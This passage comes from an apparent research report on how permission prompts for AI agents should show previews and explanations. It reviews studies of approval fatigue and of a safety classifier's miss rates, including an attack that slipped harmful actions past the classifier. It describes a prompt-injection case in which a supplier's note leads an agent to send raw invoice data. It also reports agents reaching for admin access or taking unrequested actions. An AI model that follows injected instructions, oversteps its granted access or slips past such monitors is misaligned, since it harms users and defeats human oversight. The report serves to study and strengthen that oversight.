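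Running commands before approval added little delay. The snapshot, tracing and clean-up took about half a second for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one. The approver's median response time was 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report. The average cost per task rose from 1.7 to 1.9 US cents. A human reviewer would need longer to read the report, and a command that takes an hour to run would also take an hour to preview.

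Caper handles only shell commands, so it would not check call (a), which reaches the company's database through a different tool. It also can't undo anything that happens outside the container.

### People judging code and queries

Nobody appears to have compared previews with explanations in real approval prompts. In the closest experiments, people judged code or database queries that a model had written, usually with minutes to spend on each.

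In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave 17 people two programming tasks with five AI suggestions for each. Eight participants saw the program's values beside the code as it ran. The other nine had to press a Run button and add print statements to see intermediate values. Three people in the Run-button group accepted wrong code and three ran out of time, while nobody in the first group did either. With so few participants, the difference could be due to chance.

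One of the mistakes shows how someone can rely on a false explanation instead of checking the code. The task was to find the most common pair of letters in a text, breaking ties alphabetically. A participant chose a suggestion partly because its opening comment said it broke ties alphabetically, but the code did not. Five of the eight people who could see the values found the problem by noticing that two pairs had the same count.

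Even an accurate explanation may fail to expose a mistake. *IntelliExplain* (2024) describes a tool that explains generated code to people with little programming experience. Of the explanations that accurately described the code, only 51.7% for SQL and 66.7% for Python revealed its errors.

In Virk and Liu's *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), ten marketing and sales professionals read explanations of data analyses without seeing the code. The researchers had checked that the explanations were faithful, warned participants that the AI often made mistakes, and offered a bonus to the best performers. Participants still missed serious flaws, including some that nobody found. They noticed explicit errors more often than omissions, so a reviewer may miss the error in "Extends Ada's trial", which omits 36 people. One participant complained that there was "no data or illustration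 to back up the results".

An explanation that leaves something out can also make readers more confident. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged assertions, lines of code that check whether a function's result meets some condition. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Explanations didn't improve their accuracy overall. When an explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions, participants were less accurate than with a complete explanation and more confident than with no explanation.

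In a follow-up, ten more programmers thought aloud while they worked. In 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion to be wrong, they had worked through an example that would break it. A preview can supply such an example when the reviewer wouldn't think of one. A reviewer is much more likely to notice the Canadian freight company in a list of affected customers than while reading `%ada%`.

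An explanation can help a reviewer understand what a statement does, but the reviewer may still not know how many customers it affects. *Ivie* (2024) found that short explanations beside generated code helped programmers understand it better than an existing tool did.

Execution results can also mislead people, because a wrong query can return a table that looks right. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) gave 12 database questions to 20 people who knew SQL. Half used a tool that wrote the SQL for them, and half wrote it by hand. The people with the tool worked faster but answered 46% of the questions correctly, against 64% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups could run their queries, and most of the wrong answers came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible table.

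Readers can spot a mistake in a result only if they have some idea of the right answer. Someone who asks a database for average sales by region usually doesn't know what the figures should be. But if the request is to change Ada's trial, the reader knows that it should affect one customer, so a row count is unusually good evidence.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2024) combined previews and explanations in *SQLucid*, which explains generated SQL step by step and can show the result of each step. They tested four versions on eight people, who had ten minutes for up to eight tasks with each version. Participants completed an average of 4.9 tasks when they saw the text explanation and only the query's final result, 5.9 when they saw the result of every step, and 6.4 when the software also highlighted the relevant data. The share of completed tasks that were correct rose only from 81.6% to 84.3%, so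 the extra information mainly saved time.

It probably did so by replacing manual checks. *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (2023) reports that 14 of 24 participants found generated SQL hard to understand and check with two older tools. One of them, a non-expert in SQL, had to go back and check the data by hand. Tian and colleagues also report that one of those tools confused users by showing results from a small sample that didn't match the full database. A preview of call (a) on a partial copy could be even more misleading, showing one row instead of 37.

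*Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts* (2018) paired a written description of each query with highlighted cells in the table. Non-experts judged 78.4% of these explanations correctly, but couldn't identify correct queries from the formal query language alone. The comparison doesn't show how much the highlighting contributed.

The largest improvement came from showing programmers concrete test cases. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 programmers whether any of several AI suggestions was correct, and if so which. They were right 40% of the time when they saw only the code, and 84% of the time when they first judged two test cases, such as whether a function should return 0 for a particular list. The software also removed suggestions that contradicted their answers, so part of the gain came from having fewer to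 read. When participants had to supply the expected results themselves, they were right 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than with code alone. On one test case, everyone who was shown a result of 0 correctly accepted it, but half of those who had to work it out got it wrong. This suggests that clients should show reviewers the row count rather than expect them to work it out from the SQL.

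### Five actions compared

The value of a preview depends on the action. The table below covers previews that a client could produce before approval.

| Action | What a preview reveals | Its cost | Its typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| File edit | The lines that will change | Reading one file | It shows a new limit but not whom the limit affects |
| Shell script | Files changed or deleted, and attempted connections | A copy of the project and a full run | The script behaves differently on the real system |
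| Database update | The affected rows, with old and new values | A search, or a transaction that briefly locks rows | The rows change before the reviewer answers |
| Email | The exact recipients, subject and text | Almost nothing | It omits the members of a mailing list |
| Payment | The recipient, the amount and perhaps a fee | A request to the payment service | A test succeeds, but the real payment fails |

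An explanation takes a model call and some of the reviewer's time, and the amount is about the same for every action. What the explanation adds and how it can go wrong vary more from action to action.

| Action | What an explanation adds | Its typical error |
|---|---|---|
| File edit | Why the file has to change | It presents an unnecessary edit as a required step |
| Shell script | Why the agent wants to run it | It describes what the script's name suggests |
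| Database update | Which customer the user meant | It leaves out the others |
| Email | Why this person should receive it | It claims the recipient is expecting the message |
| Payment | Which invoice or refund it is for | It cites an invoice that someone has already paid |

For shell scripts and database updates, the preview should take priority because the effects depend on files or data that the payload doesn't contain. For a file edit, the diff already shows the exact new text. An explanation is useful mainly when the reviewer can't tell what the edit is for, as with call (b).

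For emails and payments, a preview adds little to the formatted arguments. It can show that €50 will go to Merchant A, but not whether the company owes Merchant A €50. The explanation therefore matters more, and the client should help the reviewer check it, for example by displaying the invoice it mentions and that invoice's payment status. The prompt should also state the consequence plainly. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) points out that technical tool names often don't express consequences such as spending or publishing.

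When an action is hard to preview, the agent can sometimes turn it into one that is easier to preview. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, dry runs and staged execution wherever the task permits them.

### Both forms on the constructed example

A colleague who hasn't read the conversation needs both forms to judge call (a), because 37 rows could be what the user wanted and the agent's reason is true. The client can expose the problem by putting the count beside the request:

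```text
37 customers' trials would change. The agent expected 1.

Request         "extend Ada's trial to 31 January 2027"
Would change    ada@example.com and 36 others        Show all
Agent's reason  The user asked for a longer trial for Ada
```

The agent has to state how many rows it expects before it learns the actual count. Fixed code then compares the two numbers and puts any difference in the first line, so the reviewer doesn't have to look for it.

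Explanations add reading time, but the experiments don't suggest that showing both a preview and an explanation doubles it. In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, participants took about 94 seconds without an explanation and 115 with a complete one, about a fifth longer, with no gain in accuracy. Results seem to add less time. Tian and colleagues' participants finished more tasks in the same time when they had more results to look at, and Fakhoury and colleagues found no significant increase in time when programmers judged test cases first.

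This favours adding a preview to a short explanation over adding a long explanation to a preview. The client can save further reading by leaving out the agent's description of the SQL, since the list of affected customers shows the effect more reliably. What remains of the explanation is one line of purpose and one expected number. Across hundreds of prompts even a few extra lines could contribute to approval fatigue, so when the numbers agree, the client can shorten the display:

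```text
1 customer's trial would change, as expected.

Request         "extend Ada's trial to 31 January 2027"
Would change    Ada Okafor, ada@example.com
                31 October 2026 -> 31 January 2027
```

The customer's name and address should stay even in this version. If the company has two customers called Ada, the agent could pick the wrong one, and both numbers would still be 1.

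## Whether reviewers read what they are shown

A prompt can name the right customer and date and still fail, because the reviewer may press "Allow" without reading it. A better display can do little good if most reviewers stop reading. Reviewers may pay less attention as prompts repeat, which researchers call approval fatigue.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

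Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic also gave the commands to the classifier model that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode, and it blocked 937 (89%).

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers approved 85% of the commands that the classifier blocked and caught only 6 of the 116 that it missed, so an ordinary approval prompt after the classifier would have added almost no protection. Anthropic reports how many commands the testers and the classifier each stopped and how often they disagreed. The other figures follow from these by subtraction.

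Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would explain the drop, but Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when the dangerous command appeared, so the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may just have been those who clicked fastest. Fatigue can account for only a small part of the misses, because about 83% of testers approved the command early on, before they had much time to tire.

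Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells Claude Code, and it published the study while making auto mode the default for its individual and team plans. Testers may also have been less careful because they had no files of their own to lose and could assume that the test environment would contain any damage. Anthropic does not report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100% on this test. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

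Data from real use suggest the same thing. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The difference is hard to interpret because a model graded the harm, and people who chose auto mode may have given their agents different work.

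### What a high approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This figure alone doesn't show that they aren't reading the prompts, because if 99% of proposed commands were harmless and useful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them.

Many users avoid at least some prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without one. Many of these rules cover every command that starts Python or a similar program, so the agent can do almost anything without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Without an automated check, the agent's actions would often run unchecked for these users.

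### What developers say they look at

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose more than one description of what they do.

| How respondents handle a request | Share |
|---|---|
| Read it carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim it | 33.6% |
| Check the file it names | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
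| Approve by default | 20.6% |

The title and the file name therefore have to convey the most important information about the action. Someone who reads only the title might still stop at "Change 37 customers' trials?"

Respondents said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6%) and at requests they didn't expect (63.6%). Call (a) changes data, but it looks expected because the user asked for a change to a trial, and only the number of customers is surprising.

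Of the respondents, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another described reading nothing when a deadline was three hours away. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure rather than preference. A client that learned from past approvals could therefore create a standing rule from approvals a user gave only because they were exhausted.

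People may also overestimate how carefully they read requests. Nearly half of these respondents said they read requests carefully, but only about one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused an obviously dangerous command. The two groups worked in different settings, so the gap doesn't directly measure exaggeration, but it is a good reason not to rely on self-reports.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, such as running destructive commands and reading files that contain secrets. It found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share was only slightly lower among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote (61%) than among the rest (67%). Developers can return to finished code later, but when they approve an action they have to predict its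 effects in the middle of a task.

Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four types of action without close review: reading secrets, accessing personal or confidential data, changing production settings, and running destructive or privileged commands. Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. That would support the use of previews, but people who enjoy checking details may simply be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review actions closely.

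Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. This suggests that warning reviewers about agents is unlikely to be enough, though it doesn't show that awareness of the risks makes people careless.

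### Approving actions that nobody requested

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan had 113 people who didn't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

All participants saw the same plain-language description of each action, but Yan varied who decided when to ask for approval. One group answered a prompt for every action. For another, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven unrequested ones. The last group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

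| | Prompt for every action | Model chose when to ask | Participants' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The rules gave the weakest protection because participants rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then usually approved the action when prompted. Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133. The experiment can't show why they approved so readily, but they may have felt that setting a rule had already dealt with the risk.

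Some of these approvals were probably what the participants wanted. In every group that received the prompt, at least 84% of people approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Reading private messages is harder to justify, but 35% of those who answered a prompt for every action approved it.

Yan also found that, in a short session, having fewer prompts didn't by itself make people more careful. The model removed eight prompts that needed no refusal, but participants blocked no more of the unrequested actions than people who answered all 18. Eighteen prompts may be too few to cause approval fatigue, so a reduction could still help over a full working day.

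### Would a better display change this?

One could argue from these findings that readable prompts hardly matter, because people approve nearly everything and miss even obvious dangers. If a better display wouldn't change this, developers would do better to work on automated checks instead.

The claim about display is weak because Anthropic reports no comparison between different ways of showing the dangerous command. Its study therefore doesn't establish whether the testers would have noticed a preview that listed the files the command would delete.

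According to Anthropic's usage figures, people reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, which is some evidence that they can pay attention. But plans differ from commands in more than form. A user may see no danger in a plan but reject it because it needs another step or because a different approach would be better. Rejecting a plan can also save hours, because it covers a whole piece of work. Rewriting commands in the style of plans therefore might not raise the rejection rate at all.

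Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) varied the display in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv` and then ask to send that file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks normal, so the request seems fine unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

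Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 for each display, made 12 decisions each. Half of the proposed actions broke the user's restrictions.

| What participants saw | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The same, with the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
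| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Approvals of harmful actions fell from 66 out of 120 with the shortest display to 29 out of 120 with the most helpful one. Approvals of harmless actions fell only from 110 to 103, so participants became more cautious mainly about harmful actions. Most of the benefit came from added information. The last change only reorganised the facts, and its effect could be due to chance. The adjusted estimate was a fall of 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a fall of 19.7 to a rise of 3.8.

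This is the most direct evidence here that display makes a difference. But six of the 12 actions in a session were harmful, which keeps people on their guard, and the session lasted only about 20 minutes. A display that helps an alert volunteer may help a developer much less on the sixtieth prompt of the day. Hossain and colleagues also call their results exploratory, because they hadn't registered their analysis in advance.

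How the work was displayed also mattered when people reviewed what an agent had already finished. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, gave 20 regular users of AI agents either a chat view alone or the chat with a diagram of the agent's steps. In 7 of 23 sessions with the chat alone and 15 of 23 with the diagram, participants correctly judged whether the task had succeeded.

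The benefit depended on whether the diagram showed the error. In one task, the user's instructions sent two groups of news articles to the wrong places. The diagram showed both routes, and five of six participants caught the mistake, compared with one of six who had only the chat. In another task, the agent treated a fictional place in a job applicant's CV as European. The diagram showed little about this error, and three of six participants caught it with the diagram, compared with two of six with only the chat.

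Participants did best when they compared sources, such as the request and the output. They were right in 17 of the 23 sessions when they did this, but in only one of the ten when they just inspected the output. This supports putting the user's request beside the action's effects in an approval prompt. However, every task contained an error, so Wu, Wang and colleagues couldn't measure how often the diagram would lead people to reject good work.

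### Automated checks and human judgement

The best case for automated decisions holds even if better displays help reviewers. A classifier can check every action without fatigue, and classifiers are already in use while many users are turning their prompts off. Even if a better prompt had tripled the refusal rate in Anthropic's test, people would still have approved more than half of the dangerous commands.

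But that test used clearly dangerous commands, which are probably the easiest for a classifier to recognise. Call (a) is an ordinary database update. To catch it, a classifier would need the user's request and the row count, as a person would. In one case Anthropic describes, a user wanted read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. Anthropic's classifier compared the action with the request and stopped it. Caper's results with observed effects suggest that good previews matter for automated reviewers too.

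Classifiers also fail in ways that a headline figure may not reflect. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier by inserting harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Yan cites a separate stress test with deliberately ambiguous user instructions, in which automated permission systems missed some actions that went too far.

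The case for human review is strongest when the right decision depends on something outside the conversation. The user may know that Ada has already cancelled, or that the company promised her a different date by phone. More developers also report intervening over misunderstandings than over danger. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task, 51% because it changed more than they requested, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

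Users still need readable prompts when approval is automated. Claude Code falls back to manual approval after its classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. The user then has to judge an agent that has repeatedly tried things the classifier flagged as risky. Anthropic's testers approved most such commands in an ordinary prompt, so the fallback prompt should at least show what the classifier blocked and why.

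### Fewer prompts, each better prepared

A middle view is that software should handle routine actions and people should get only a few prompts with good previews, which would keep the reading time manageable. At the median times in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, 100 short prompts would take 27 minutes and 100 of the most helpful ones would take 55 minutes, but ten of the most helpful ones would take less than six.

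Showing reviewers fewer prompts isn't enough by itself. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, and Yan's participants didn't refuse more when they had fewer prompts. If the middle view is right, much of the benefit has to come from better preparation. The client also has to ask for approval at the right moments. Developers in the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues most wanted agents to pause before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code (65%) and when instructions were ambiguous (57%).

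In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) treat the timing of checks as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people supervise agents. Participants typically checked the result, searched the history for the mistake, corrected it and had the agent redo the work. Frequent checks interrupt the user, while a single check at the end can mean redoing almost everything. Their model therefore schedules checks to minimise the expected total time. In a study with 48 people, tasks took 13.54% less time with these intermediate checks than with one check at the end, and 39 participants (81%) preferred them.

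A simplified calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose a check takes *c* seconds, each step goes wrong with probability *p*, and redoing a step takes *r* seconds. With a check every *k* steps, checking costs *c*/*k* seconds per step. An error happens on average about *k*/2 steps before the next check, so redoing work costs about *prk*/2 seconds per step. The total is lowest when

*k* = √(2*c*/(*pr*))

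With *c* = 20, *p* = 0.05 and *r* = 8, the best interval between checks is ten steps. If errors became a quarter as common, it would double to 20.

This calculation assumes that the user notices every error at the next check and that the agent can redo the work. An email to 37 customers can't be unsent, so it needs approval beforehand wherever it falls in the schedule. For actions that are easy to reverse, Yan suggests a short countdown in which the user can cancel before the action runs automatically.

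The remaining prompts should also look different when something is unusual. Wu, Wermke and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study which found that people habituated less to security warnings that changed in appearance. An approval prompt could be short when the row count matches the agent's expectation and longer when it doesn't, so that the extra length indicates a mismatch. Changing colours at random would make prompts harder to read.

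The main risk is that the software may filter out a prompt that a person should have seen. In Anthropic's test, the classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and under this arrangement no person would have seen them before they ran. Logs and ways to undo damage would still be necessary.

### An experiment that could decide it

Wu, Wermke and colleagues leave open whether previews lead to better decisions and whether people review less closely as requests build up in a session. One experiment could test both:

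1. Recruit people who use agents at work, and pay them for correct, finished tasks. Careless approvals and needless refusals should both cost them something.
2. Assign each person at random to one display: raw JSON, a formatted card, a card with an explanation, a card with a preview, or a card with both. The agent's proposed actions stay the same.
3. Run sessions of at least 100 prompts, since refusals in Anthropic's study were lowest after 50.
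4. Plant one harmful action per person, early or late at random. Someone who has caught one error will probably look harder for the next. Some people should get an obviously dangerous command, others a call like (a) or an unrequested edit like (b).
5. Give other participants a harmless twin of each planted action. The twin of call (a) would use the same SQL on a database where only Ada's address matches. The raw JSON would then be identical in both cases, and only the preview would differ.
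6. Count the harmful actions that people approve, the harmless ones they refuse, and the time they take.
7. Give a classifier the same actions with the same information, and count its errors in the same way.

The experiment would be large but feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 13.6% to 25% between two displays, it would need about 190 people per display, each shown a planted error. Five displays would need about 950 people, fewer than Anthropic hired. The experiment would also need participants to see the harmless twins, and still more to compare early and late prompts separately.

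To weigh both kinds of mistake, let *q* be the share of proposed actions that are harmful, *m* the share of those that people approve, and *f* the share of harmless actions they refuse. If a harmful action costs *H* and refusing a harmless one costs *C*, the average cost per prompt is

*qmH* + (1 − *q*)*fC*

Hossain and colleagues' results show why *f* matters. Their most helpful display lowered *m* from 55.0% to 24.2% but raised *f* from 8.3% to 14.2%, although the rise in *f* could be due to chance. If these rates held when only 1% of actions were harmful, then, leaving aside reading time, the display would be worth using only if a harmful action was at least 19 times as bad as a needless refusal. It would clearly be worth using to prevent the deletion of a customer database, but not to prevent a badly named file.

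If people late in a long session approved planted errors equally often whichever display they saw, the case for automated decisions would be much stronger. If previews helped only early in the session, developers should first reduce the number of prompts. If a preview still helped after 100 prompts, without causing many more needless refusals, that would justify keeping people in charge of the actions it can show clearly.
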